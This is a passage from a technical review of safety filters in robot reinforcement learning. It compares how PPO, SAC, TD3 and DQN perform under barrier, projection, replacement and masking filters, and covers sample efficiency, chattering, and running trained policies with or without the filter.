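Without a penalty, replacement gave returns about 0.06 higher than projection on average, but three quarters of that gap came from discrete PPO. The average gap over the other four learners was less than 0.02, and continuous PPO did better with projection. Results for discrete PPO also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for both methods. The evidence for replacement is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

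Discrete PPO also performed much better than the continuous learners on the quadrotor without a filter. It reached a reward of −0.11 and had no violations in the test flights, while TD3, SAC and continuous PPO all failed, with rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 and violation rates of 94% to 96%. Every filter greatly improved the continuous learners. For discrete PPO, projection without a penalty reduced the reward to −0.34, and only random replacement kept it at about the unfiltered level.

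The two versions of PPO use the same learning algorithm, so the set of available actions can matter as much as the algorithm. A short list of actions may make this quadrotor easier to control. DQN, which also chooses from a list, had the highest rewards.

The SAC results show that reward alone is not enough to judge a combination of learner and filter. With projection, SAC's reward was only 0.05 lower than with random replacement, but the filter still corrected about half its actions after training, ten times as many as with replacement. A correction penalty hardly changed this, though the same penalty reduced corrections for discrete PPO from 46% to 2%.

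Replacing unsafe actions with a fallback controller's action instead of a random one also had mixed effects. Without a penalty, it raised continuous PPO's reward from −0.39 to −0.27, but lowered discrete PPO's from −0.13 to −0.34 and slightly lowered the other three algorithms' rewards. Masking was the best method for TD3, with a reward of −0.16, but among the worst for continuous PPO, with −0.43. DQN's reward was only −0.15 with masking, compared with −0.05 to −0.09 in the table.

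Which action to record also depends on the learner. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from training curves averaged over all five learners that recording executed actions helps when the filter uses projection. In the test flights, it improved TD3's reward from −0.25 to −0.21 and DQN's from −0.09 to −0.06, and made almost no difference to SAC. But the reward for both versions of PPO fell to −0.44, so the average over all five learners was slightly worse than when proposed actions were recorded. Krasowski and colleagues do, however, recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy learners.

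### The advice against projection

Krasowski and colleagues generally advise against projection, although barrier filters normally use it. Small numerical errors sometimes left their optimisation problem without a solution, so they needed a fallback controller or an earlier solution in reserve. Projection was also complicated to program and intervened more often than replacement. They say it may still be the most suitable choice for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

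A barrier filter may reduce some of these problems. The filter in the benchmark corresponds to the discrete barrier condition with η = 1, so the machine can reach the edge of the safe set, where a small error can rule out every action. A smaller η would slow the machine down earlier, and the closed formula, where it applies, would remove the need for a solver. The benchmark did not test such a filter, so how much it would help is unknown.

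The frequent corrections are harder to dismiss. A smaller η makes a barrier filter reject more actions in the same state, so a policy that has not adapted to it could need even more corrections.

### One projection under TD3 and SAC

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues used a larger set of robots in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. They compared nine variants of TD3 and four of SAC on a simulated robot arm and three simulated walking or running robots, with twelve limits on the joint torques. Some of these limits cap the robot's power, and others change with its joint angles.

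The limits apply only to the current action and do not keep the robot in a safe set, so a robot that stays within them can still fall over. But projecting a torque onto these limits changes the learner's data in the same way as projecting it onto a barrier constraint, so the results are useful for judging how projection affects learners.

The simplest arrangement, which treats the projection as part of the environment and trains the critic on proposed actions, worked with both learners. SAC had the higher average return under nine of the twelve limits, though often by a small margin. With a penalty for violating the limits, each learner did better under six of them. Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with this arrangement as a first choice because it is easy to program, runs fast and was among the three best methods under most of the limits.

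The details of the learner mattered more when TD3's critic trained on executed actions. The critic then evaluated unfiltered proposals, which creates the missing-data problem described earlier. On the robot arm with a limit on the combined size of the two torques, the average return was −4.7, compared with 17.8 when the critic trained on proposals. On one of the walking robots, the return fell from 3,959 to 856. Adding a penalty restored performance on some tasks but not on others, and the return on that walking robot still reached only 931.

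Kasaura and colleagues also tested radial squashing, which closely resembles the hyperbolic-tangent version of the ray mask from the previous section:

a_safe = c + tanh(‖a − c‖ / ‖b − c‖) · (b − c)

Here c is the centre of the allowed set, and b is the point where the line from c through a leaves that set. This mapping also avoids aliasing and lets SAC compute the probability density it needs.

Radial squashing was less reliable than projection, even though it looks like a good match for SAC. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. In the projection columns, the critic was trained on proposed actions.

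| Robot and limit | Projection, TD3 | Projection, SAC | Radial squashing, TD3 | Radial squashing, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, combined torque | 17.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Arm, torque limit that depends on a joint angle | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.8 | −2.3 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 8,255 | 9,448 | 8,736 | 7,904 |
| Hopper, power and angle-dependent torque | 3,179 | 3,257 | 3,251 | 3,300 |
| Walker2d, power and angle-dependent torque | 3,959 | 3,828 | 3,467 | 3,961 |

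In the second row, the mapping worked well with TD3 but failed completely with SAC. Kasaura and colleagues do not know why and leave the question to future work. On Walker2d, SAC did better than TD3 with the same mapping, so a test on that robot alone would not have revealed the problem.

These returns may make unstable learners look better than they are, because Kasaura and colleagues evaluated each policy regularly during training and reported the return of the best version, not the last one. A learner that found a good policy and then lost it would still score well.

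### PPO and SAC with four filters

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* compared PPO and SAC under four kinds of filter. Two replace unsafe actions with those of a backup controller, and two project unsafe actions using barrier constraints. In each pair, one filter uses a predefined safe set and the other simulates the backup controller. The pendulum task used only the replacement filter that simulates the backup controller, but the two docking tasks allowed all four.

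The study concludes that PPO benefits more from training with a filter than SAC does. This may be because PPO, an on-policy learner, soon discards its old data, so it has more to gain if the filter keeps its latest steps in useful states. But the comparison was uneven. As noted earlier, the docking rewards suited PPO. PPO also had separate settings for the pendulum and for docking, while SAC had the same discount factor and learning rates on every task.

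The two learners had different objectives on the pendulum. PPO used a discount factor of 0, so it considered only the immediate reward, while SAC used 0.99. Either setting can lead to good behaviour on this task because the reward falls as soon as the pendulum tilts. But a difference in their results could come from the discount factor as easily as from on-policy versus off-policy learning.

### Which results carried over

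Recent studies often make broad claims about learners but test only one. For example, Oh and colleagues trained only SAC under their filters, with five seeds on each of two tasks. SAC learned successfully under two filters, but this is not evidence about whether PPO or TD3 would.

*FAITH* (2026) tests whether a learned filter can be reused. After training a filter together with a policy, the researchers froze the filter and trained a new policy through it with PPO. In one environment, the new policy had a return of −221.1 and was safe 99.98% of the time. PPO with an exactly known barrier function had a return of −219.4 and was always safe. The filter was therefore useful beyond the training run that produced it, but this test did not include a different learning algorithm.

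The table lists the studies that changed the learner, including Markgraf and colleagues' comparison of TD3 and A2C from the previous section.

| Study | Filter | Learners | Tasks | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Orosz and colleagues | barrier filter with a learned error margin | TRPO, DDPG | pendulum, car following | safety on both tasks; good control with both learners only on the pendulum |
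| Krasowski and colleagues | projection, replacement and masking with one safe set | TD3, SAC, DQN, continuous and discrete PPO | pendulum, quadrotor | safety in every combination; the best method varied by learner |
| *Ablation Study* | backup-controller and barrier filters | PPO, SAC | pendulum, spacecraft docking in 2D and 3D | PPO benefited more than SAC, but the settings favoured PPO |
| Kasaura and colleagues | projection and other mappings, for limits on the current action | TD3, SAC | four robots, twelve limits | projection worked with both if the critic trained on proposals; radial squashing sometimes failed with SAC |
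| Markgraf and colleagues | projection in the environment or in the policy | TD3, A2C | pendulum, quadrotor, navigation, household energy | A2C learned identically in both places without remedies; TD3 did not |

Of these five groups, only Markgraf and colleagues report tuning each learner themselves, and they did so without a filter. Kasaura and colleagues used published settings that other developers had tuned for each learner and robot. Krasowski and colleagues list separate settings for each learner and task, but used the same settings with every filter. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues do not mention tuning when they describe their experiments. None of the five reports tuning each learner separately for each filter.

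The missing searches could change the rankings. Kasaura and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a batch size of 16 because the tuned batch sizes made one of their methods too slow. On HalfCheetah with the power limit, TD3's return under projection fell from 8,255 to 5,826, and SAC's fell from 9,448 to 8,059. Changing that one setting nearly doubled the gap between the two learners.

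## Choosing a base learner for sample efficiency

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs few interactions with its environment to reach a given return. This matters most on a real robot, where every interaction takes time and adds wear to the parts. With a fast simulator, an engineer may do better with a learner that needs many interactions but little computing time. Two projects with the same filter may therefore need different learners.

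### Steps, computing time and violations

Training under a filter can be judged on at least three measures, where lower is better: environment steps, computing time, and the number of violations before the policy is good. Environment steps are the actions that the machine or simulator executes. Computing time also includes the filter's calculations and the neural network updates. A method can lower one measure and raise another. For example, the filtered PPO of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reached a return of 200 in fewer steps than standard PPO, but took more computing time.

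The number of steps a learner needs depends on how researchers set the target return. Suppose learner A levels off at a return of 100, and learner B at 200. A reaches 80 after 50,000 steps, while B reaches 80 after 30,000 and 160 after 80,000. B is faster if the target is a return of 80, but A is faster if the target is 80% of each learner's final return, even though B has the better policy.

Comparing learners after the same number of episodes can mislead too. If an unfiltered car crashes after 50 steps on average and a filtered one always drives for 250, a hundred episodes give the filtered learner five times as much data. Comparing returns after the same number of steps avoids both problems, but it can favour a learner that improves quickly at first over one that ends up better.

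### Replay and parallel simulation

Off-policy learners usually need fewer steps because they store their experience and reuse it. Oh and colleagues used a batch of 256 recorded steps for each SAC update. A learner that makes one update of this size after every new step uses each record about 256 times on average. PPO might go over a new batch ten times before discarding it.

Using one step 256 times is less useful than collecting 256 new steps, and training a critic repeatedly on old data can cause errors. But reusing data is worth the extra computation when new data are slow to collect. A robot that acts 20 times a second needs about 83 minutes to collect 100,000 steps and almost six days to collect 10 million.

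Parallel simulation reverses this. If 4,096 simulated robots each take 50 steps a second, they produce 10 million steps in 49 seconds. One update per step would require more than 200,000 updates a second. An off-policy learner can make fewer updates per step, but that loses much of the benefit of replay. A buffer of 100,000 steps, the size used in Oh and colleagues' experiments, would also fill after 25 steps per robot.

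PPO suits this situation because it makes a few updates from a large batch of fresh data, and averaging over the batch removes much of the noise in the gradient. Mestres and colleagues trained PPO this way, in 4,096 copies of a navigation task. This argument for PPO is based on arithmetic and common practice, as none of the comparisons in the previous section tested both kinds of learner at this scale.

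### What a filter changes

A safety filter can reduce the number of training steps needed by preventing crashes that end episodes early. Suppose an unfiltered learner has a 1% chance of crashing at each step of a 1,000-step episode. Its episodes last about 100 steps on average, and fewer than one in a hundred reaches step 500, so it collects almost no data from the later part of the task. PPO may benefit more than SAC from preventing crashes, because SAC can keep the few long episodes in its replay buffer and reuse them.

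A filter also limits the information available to the learner, both through action aliasing and because the training data never show what happens after an unsafe action. The learner doesn't need this information while the filter stays in place, but less varied data can still slow learning.

If the filter changes during training, stored data can become wrong. When the policy proposes 1 m/s at x = 0.8, an early filter with a wide error margin might execute 0.2 m/s, which moves the point to 0.82. Later, with a smaller margin, the filter might execute 0.4 m/s for the same proposal, which moves the point to 0.84. A buffer of proposed actions then contains outdated results, whereas PPO has already discarded them. SAC can avoid the problem by storing executed actions, since executing 0.2 m/s at x = 0.8 still moves the point to 0.82.

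The filter's computing time matters more for learners with fast updates. Suppose a simulator step takes 0.1 milliseconds, the filter 1 millisecond and a SAC update 5 milliseconds. Adding the filter makes SAC's training take about 20% longer. If PPO's updates average only 0.1 milliseconds per step, the same filter makes its training take six times as long. Larger filters can take much longer to run. Kushwaha and Biron note that a standard solver's worst-case time grows with the cube of the number of variables and constraints, so doubling both can multiply that time by eight.

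A valid safety filter prevents violations with every learner, which leaves only environment steps and computing time to compare. If the filter is imperfect, each extra step is another chance for a violation, so a sample-efficient learner may also be safer.

### SAC with a robust barrier layer

Emam and colleagues chose SAC for its sample efficiency and then tried to reduce the number of steps further. They used the robust barrier filter described earlier, which estimates the model's error with Gaussian processes, and made two changes to the training.

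Emam and colleagues put the filter in the policy and passed gradients back through the quadratic program. SAC's bonus for random behaviour is calculated from the action's probability density, which may not exist once the filter has projected the action, so they used the density of the proposed action instead. The learner can therefore earn the bonus for varied proposals even when the filter turns them all into the same action.

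Second, they added synthetic data from the partly learned model:

1. The program fits the Gaussian processes to the real steps collected so far.
2. It draws starting states at random from those steps.
3. From each one, it simulates a few steps with the current policy, the filter and the corrected model.
4. It stores the simulated steps in a separate buffer, from which SAC takes its training batches.

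The real steps improve the model and supply starting states, while the policy learns from the simulated steps. The simulated runs have to be short because the model's errors add up. If the model misplaces the point by 1 centimetre per step, its prediction could be off by 5 centimetres after 5 steps and by half a metre after 50. The method also requires the reward function and the constraints in advance, so it may not work for a robot that has to detect obstacles as it goes.

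Emam and colleagues tested the changes on two simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In the first, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting round obstacles, while an unknown disturbance imitated a slope. The second was a version of RL-CBF's car-following task, in which the controlled car had to accelerate and brake as little as possible while staying at least 3.5 metres from its neighbours. Both baselines were SAC with a barrier filter in the environment, and one also had RL-CBF's second network, which learns to reproduce the filter's corrections.

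| Version of SAC | Wheeled robot | Car following |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | learned the task | learned nothing useful in several runs |
| The same, with a correction network | learned the task | slower than both new versions |
| Differentiable filter | slightly faster than the baselines | much faster than the baselines |
| Differentiable filter and synthetic data | fastest | much faster than the baselines |

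No version violated a constraint. The differentiable filter helped little on the first task. Emam and colleagues attribute this to the round obstacles, around which the filter's corrections change smoothly and are easy to learn from data. In the car task, the filter can make the car brake or accelerate abruptly. If the learner records its proposed actions, these corrections appear in its data as sudden changes in how the car behaves.

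The gradients through the filter probably explain little of the gain in the car task. The learner's only action there is the car's acceleration, so the filter's Jacobian is almost zero whenever the filter corrects that action, as in the wall example. A more likely reason is that the critic learned the value of the executed acceleration and did not have to learn the filter's abrupt changes. The gain may not carry over to other off-policy learners. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, TD3 did worse on three of four tasks with the filter in the policy unless they added a remedy.

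As with TD3, putting the filter in the policy makes training slower, although the finished controller still solves only one quadratic program per step. All the versions had a filter, so these experiments cannot show how many steps filtering itself saves.

### Estimating the disturbance or learning a model

The choice of filter can affect the number of training steps as much as the choice of learner. A filter that learns its model error with a Gaussian process has little data at first, so its error bounds are either wide, which restricts exploration, or unreliable. The disturbance observer of Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan gives accurate estimates almost from the start. They combined it with SAC and compared the combination to their own version of RL-CBF, running each five times.

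On a simulated wheeled robot, the observer version consistently converged within 60 episodes, while the Gaussian-process version needed at least 90 and varied more between runs. The difference was larger for a quadrotor following a path. The observer version converged in fewer than 2,000 episodes, but in most runs the Gaussian-process version had not found an equally good policy after 6,000.

The observer's estimates of the quadrotor's disturbance were off by less than 5% throughout training. The Gaussian process was still less accurate after 600,000 steps, and training with it took about three times as long per thousand steps. The table shows the quadrotor's violation rates, including those for a Gaussian-process version that started from a policy trained on the uncorrected model.

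| Filter | Episodes 1–500 | 501–1,000 | 1,001–1,500 | 1,501–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance observer | 15.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian process | 91.4% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| Gaussian process, pre-trained policy | 30.8% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 7.8% |

If these rates are shares of episodes, the observer version had 93 episodes with violations, compared with 1,356 for the Gaussian process and 407 for the pre-trained version. Pre-training therefore cut violations by about 70% without any change to the filter. It used extra simulated experience that is not included in the table, but an engineer with even a rough simulator can generate this with little effort.

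The observer did better in this comparison, but the comparison does not show how a better Gaussian-process filter would perform. Wider error bounds would probably have reduced the violations but slowed exploration. The two approaches can also work together. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines an observer with a learned model of the dynamics that the known model misses.

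### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues did include an unfiltered learner. They trained SAC on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, with a rollout-based filter, a value-based filter or no filter. They also trained CPO, and they ran each method with five seeds.

The machine was a small car with a motor for each of its two front wheels. In the Goal task, it earned reward for getting closer to a goal and had to avoid four pillars and a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The comparison covered the first 100,000 steps on Goal and the first 150,000 on Circle.

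| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | none | about the same as the value-based filter | highest, and reached fastest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than either baseline | some, but fewer than either baseline | at least as high as plain SAC | about the same as plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | second most | most | no higher than with a filter | clearly below the rollout-based filter |
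| CPO | most | second most | much lower | almost none |

When Oh and colleagues trained CPO until it converged, it caught up with the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it reached about the same return as plain SAC but a lower return than SAC with the rollout-based filter.

The paper attributes the different speed-ups to the layout of the tasks. On Circle, the reward encourages the car to drive fast near the wall, so the learner often crashes. Each crash ends the episode, and the learner loses the rest of its practice. The rollout-based filter prevents these crashes, so more of the data come from useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the pillars and the wall anyway, so the filter has fewer crashes to prevent and saves few steps.

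This explanation is plausible, but the value-based filter also prevented many crashes on Circle and did not give the same speed-up. Perhaps the crashes it let through still slowed learning, or perhaps it blocked too many useful actions. Moving the wall further from the circle would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, the rollout-based filter's advantage should shrink.

CPO's slow progress is weak evidence against limits on expected cost. CPO is on-policy and SAC is off-policy, so CPO would probably have needed more steps even without a cost limit. Oh and colleagues write that all methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists 64 neurons per hidden layer for CPO's policy and 256 for SAC's networks. Comparing CPO with TRPO trained with the same filter would be fairer, because CPO is TRPO with a cost limit.

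The budgets also leave out the training needed to build the filters. Both filters relied on a fallback policy and a safety value function, which took 2 million steps to train, 20 times the Goal budget. The violation counts also exclude any failures during that training. Reusing the filter for other tasks would spread those 2 million steps across them. The rollout-based filter also simulates up to 100 steps to check each action, so 100,000 training steps can require 10 million more simulated ones.

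Oh and colleagues conclude that safety filtering preserves the best achievable performance regardless of the learning algorithm. Their theorem supports this under its assumptions. But all their filtered policies used SAC, so the experiments can't show whether PPO would learn faster on Circle with the filter, or whether SAC needs fewer steps than PPO when both use a filter.

### Where the 30 to 60% figure comes from

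In their review, Kushwaha and Biron report that learners with barrier filters need 30–60% fewer samples than unfiltered learners on the inverted pendulum and in car following. An engineer could use this figure to decide how much robot time to book. The review cites two papers for these methods, the original RL-CBF paper and one by Emam and colleagues, but neither reports this figure.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues show learning curves in which filtered learners improve faster, but they give no percentage. A reader could estimate one from the curves, but the estimate would depend on the chosen target return. No useful estimate is possible for DDPG in car following, because DDPG never found a good controller with or without the filter. Emam and colleagues did not test a pendulum, and all the learners in their sample-efficiency experiments had filters, so those results cannot show that filtered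 learning needs fewer samples than unfiltered learning.

According to the review, differences between benchmarks, constraints and metrics generally rule out direct numerical comparisons. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a good filter often speeds up learning when crashes would otherwise interrupt it, but it does not justify planning for 30–60% fewer steps.

### How to choose a learner

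No study tests all the relevant learners with the same barrier filter while tuning each one separately, so the following procedure combines experimental evidence with judgement.

1. **Find the scarcest resource.** Estimate how long a million steps would take, including the filter's calculations, and add the cost of building the filter. This is mostly arithmetic, but deciding how much a damaged robot matters compared with a week of computing is a judgement.

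2. **Test the filter before choosing a learner.** Run it with random and deliberately bad proposals. The evidence for this step is strong: valid filters kept the machine safe with every learner that researchers tested, while the quadrotor with an invalid barrier function had violations even with an accurate disturbance estimate.

3. **If steps are scarce, start with SAC.** Treat the filter as part of the environment and record proposed actions, unless the filter changes during training. Kasaura and colleagues recommend this arrangement after testing it on four simulated robots, and the results of Oh and colleagues show that SAC can learn well under a filter. Preferring SAC to PPO on a real robot is still a judgement, because these experiments were all in simulation. If a short list of actions is enough to control the machine, DQN is also worth trying, since it had the highest rewards on Krasowski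 and colleagues' quadrotor.

4. **If simulation is cheap and runs in parallel, start with PPO.** Record proposed actions and use a closed formula for the filter where one exists. The experiments clearly support recording proposed actions with PPO, but choosing PPO over SAC here is a judgement based on the costs of data and updates.

5. **If the filter learns during training, check for outdated data.** An off-policy learner can store executed actions, provided it also filters every action that its critic evaluates. This follows from how replay works, but no experiment here isolates the effect. A disturbance observer may avoid the need to learn a model, and it did better than a Gaussian process on both tasks where researchers compared them.

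6. **If learning stalls, look at the corrections before replacing the learner.** In the cart experiment from *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, a small correction penalty rescued all four of the failed SAC runs. A differentiable filter helped SAC in car following, and synthetic data helped on the wheeled robot. The evidence for each of these remedies comes from a few simulated tasks, so the order in which to try them is a judgement.

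7. **Compare at least two learners on the actual task.** Tune each one with the filter switched on, use several seeds, and compare returns after the same number of steps as well as after the same computing time. Earlier experiments support this step, because the best combination of learner and filter changed from task to task. How many seeds and settings to try depends on the budget, but the final comparison should use new seeds so that a lucky run during tuning doesn't decide the result.

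## Running the trained policy with and without the filter

After training, an engineer can keep the filter, remove it or replace it. A filter built for one policy may also correct another. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Guarantee in use | Performance to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only at deployment | the filter's own, for any policy | often lower than without the filter, with a risk of jerky motion |
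| Filter in training and at deployment | the filter's own, in both phases | usually the best under that filter |
| Filter in training only | none | anything from slightly worse to useless |
| Old filter over a new policy | the old one, if the machine, the failure conditions and the error bounds still match | as with a filter added at deployment, unless the new policy also trained with it |

### Adding a filter after training

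The main advantage of adding a filter after training is that the policy can stay as it is. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns objects without dropping them. The paper reports that retraining the task policy takes 28 to 30 hours per object. Training a filter on top of the frozen policy took 2.5 hours, plus 1.8 hours for a version that works from depth images.

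A filter added after training can also act on the policy's input. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictive filter to a trained walking policy for a four-legged robot. The filter moves the planned footholds before they reach the policy, which still chooses all the joint commands. On a real robot in cluttered surroundings, violations fell substantially while the footholds changed little.

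Correcting the policy's output is riskier. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies trained without a filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) observed the effects of this correction on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They applied the same type of barrier filter to two policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, trained with reinforcement learning to copy reference motions. The reference motion was a reach that led into a basketball.

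Neither baseline policy, TWIST2 or SONIC, had trained with the filter. With TWIST2, the robot violated the clearance limit 47% of the time, and operators had to stop five of ten trials because it thrashed violently. With SONIC, it violated the limit 7.6% of the time, and operators did not have to stop any trials. The two policies differ in several ways, including whether they receive the robot's position in the room, so the trials do not show which difference caused the gap in results. They do show that a filter working well with one policy is weak evidence that it will work well with another.

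### Chattering

Mohnot and colleagues attribute the thrashing partly to a conflict between the filter and the policy's objective. When the filter keeps the hand away from the ball, a tracking error remains, so the policy reaches forward again. This repeated pushing and stopping is called chattering.

In the wall example, suppose the policy always proposes 1 m/s, and the filter substitutes −3 m/s for any velocity that would take the point through the wall. From 0.65 m, the point moves to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 m. Another step would take it to 1.05 m, so the filter sends it back to 0.65 m. The point stays safe but moves back and forth over 30 centimetres every 0.4 seconds.

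Projection filters can chatter too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that an ordinary predictive filter minimises only the present correction, so it may let a drone fly very close to a limit and then need a large correction to send it back. The rapid commands can also push the drone outside the conditions in which engineers measured the model's error and so undermine the safety guarantee.

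They measure chattering mainly by how fast the commands change:

√( Σₖ ‖(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)/Δt‖² )

where uₖ is the executed action at step k and Δt is the length of a step. They also record the largest correction, which indicates jerks, and the number of corrections. In the wall example, the largest correction is 4 m/s and the filter intervenes on every fourth step.

Their remedy is to minimise future corrections as well:

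minimise Σⱼ wⱼ ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

Here uⱼ is the planned action j steps ahead, and π(xⱼ) is the action the policy would propose at that step. The filter estimates these proposals by running the policy on the filter's own model. In the experiments wⱼ was 0.85ʲ, so later corrections counted less. Setting M = 1 gives the ordinary filter. The safety constraints are the same, so the proof that the filter can always find another plan still holds.

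They tested this on a real Crazyflie drone, whose hand-designed controller steered it toward positions and speeds beyond the limits. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps.

| Filter | Command changes, m/s | Largest correction, m | Number of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
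| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |
| M = 1, with a penalty on command changes | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |

With M = 10, the drone's swings near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter intervened more often, but earlier and more gently. The filter may now change an action that is currently safe, so it is no longer least restrictive. It also needs to know what the policy would do in future states, which it can't query a human pilot for.

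In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the same change helped with a linear controller, PPO and SAC. Command changes fell by up to 73%, but looking ten steps ahead made each filter calculation about 60% slower.

Training with the filter can also reduce chattering, because a correction penalty discourages the policy from proposing the actions that cause it. In the simulated quadrotor experiments described earlier, filtered training made the commands much smoother, though so did an ordinary penalty for violations. Filtered training can also be combined with longer prediction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with M = 1 and tested with M = 2, which reduced chattering for every policy.

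### Keeping the filter on after training with it

A policy trained with its filter can learn to achieve its task despite the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This is also the arrangement that the optimality theorem covers.

But a policy can only avoid corrections that it can predict. Suppose a humanoid's policy does not observe a ball that lies just to the left or just to the right of its planned hand path. The policy proposes the same motion in both cases until the filter intervenes, so a penalty on corrections cannot teach it which way to move. The filtered environment is then no longer an MDP in terms of what the policy observes.

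Mohnot and colleagues gave their policies information that the filter already computes for the nearest obstacle, including the barrier value, its rate of change, and the direction in which an action would move the robot away from the limit. The policies also received a short history of this information and of the filter's corrections. Separately, the researchers tested penalties for large corrections, unsafe proposed actions, and slack in the filter's optimization problem.

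The table shows the share of time in violation on simulated household tasks, averaged over three training seeds. The filter was on in every test.

| Further training of the policy | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
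| With all three | 1.7% | 11.3% |

Simply turning on the filter during training helped both policies only moderately. Constraint information made a much larger difference for TWIST2 than for SONIC. Adaptation also raised SONIC's average tracking error, from 7.1 to 12.6 centimetres after filtered training and to 13.1 with the full method.

On the real G1, the full method reduced TWIST2's violation time from 47% to 8% and eliminated the emergency stops. SONIC's violation time fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but its tracking error more than doubled. Some violations remained with the filter running, and Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional safety guarantee, because the filter acts only at intervals, its model has errors, and it may use slack.

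### CBF-RL: a filter for training only

*CBF-RL*, first published in October 2025 and revised since, uses a barrier filter during training so that the robot can later run without one. Its *dual* version uses both the filter and a reward term.

The filter treats the robot as a point whose velocity v the policy chooses. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the barrier condition is ∇h·v ≥ −αh. When the policy's velocity violates this condition, the filter executes the closest safe velocity, v_safe, instead. It computes v_safe with the closed-form formula for a single constraint given in the section on barrier functions.

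The formula comes from continuous time, while a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. The paper proves that, after k steps,

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, so a robot that starts in the safe set can leave it only slightly. For a flat wall, μ is already zero. The proof requires a smooth h, however, and the distance to the nearest of several obstacles has a kink wherever two are equally close. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the paper's own navigation task.

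The reward term is

r_cbf = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part measures how badly the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second part penalises the correction but never falls below −1. Both are zero for a safe proposal. In the wall example, with α = 2 and σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1 m/s at x = 0.8 gets −0.60 from the first part and −0.76 from the second, while a proposal of 3 m/s gets −2.6 and −1.

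The navigation task multiplies this term by 100, while moving straight to the goal at full speed earns 20 per step. Training therefore strongly favors a policy that proposes safe actions itself.

### What remains when the filter comes off

In the navigation experiment, a point robot moved among random obstacles in a walled square. The researchers trained four versions of the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments. The dual version had both the filter and the reward term, one version had only the filter, one had only the reward term, and the nominal version had neither. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

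| Training | Run-time filter on | Run-time filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Nominal | not tested | 51.4% |

When both were run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the nominal policy, which was trained without one. Because of action aliasing, training with the filter gave the policy little information about which proposed actions were safe.

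Most of the dual policy's ability to run without the filter seems to come from the reward term. Its lead over reward-only training is 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Under random disturbances of about 20% of the top speed, the lead grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments, but it could still reflect luck in training, since the paper does not report results over several training seeds.

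The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when both filtered versions learned quickly and avoided violations. The experiment did not test the nominal policy with a filter added at deployment, so it cannot show how much filtered training improves performance with the filter on.

The paper then tests dual training on a real Unitree G1 robot. A policy trained in 4,096 simulated copies controlled the 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. In the first task, the robot had to avoid obstacles even when its velocity command led straight into them. It located the obstacles with a camera, treated them as cylinders, and steered around them without a run-time filter.

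The second task was climbing stairs without seeing them. The barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, chosen to keep the robot from stubbing its toes. The simulator supplied this distance during training, but on the real robot the policy had to infer the stairs from the robot's joints and movements. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and several outdoor staircases. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier additions.

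These demonstrations show that the learned behaviour can carry over to a real humanoid, but the paper gives no hardware success rates, so how reliably it does so is unknown. All the experiments use PPO. Whether policies trained with SAC or TD3 would retain as much of the behaviour without the filter is therefore untested, although the paper describes the method as independent of the learner.

### Why engineers may still want to remove it

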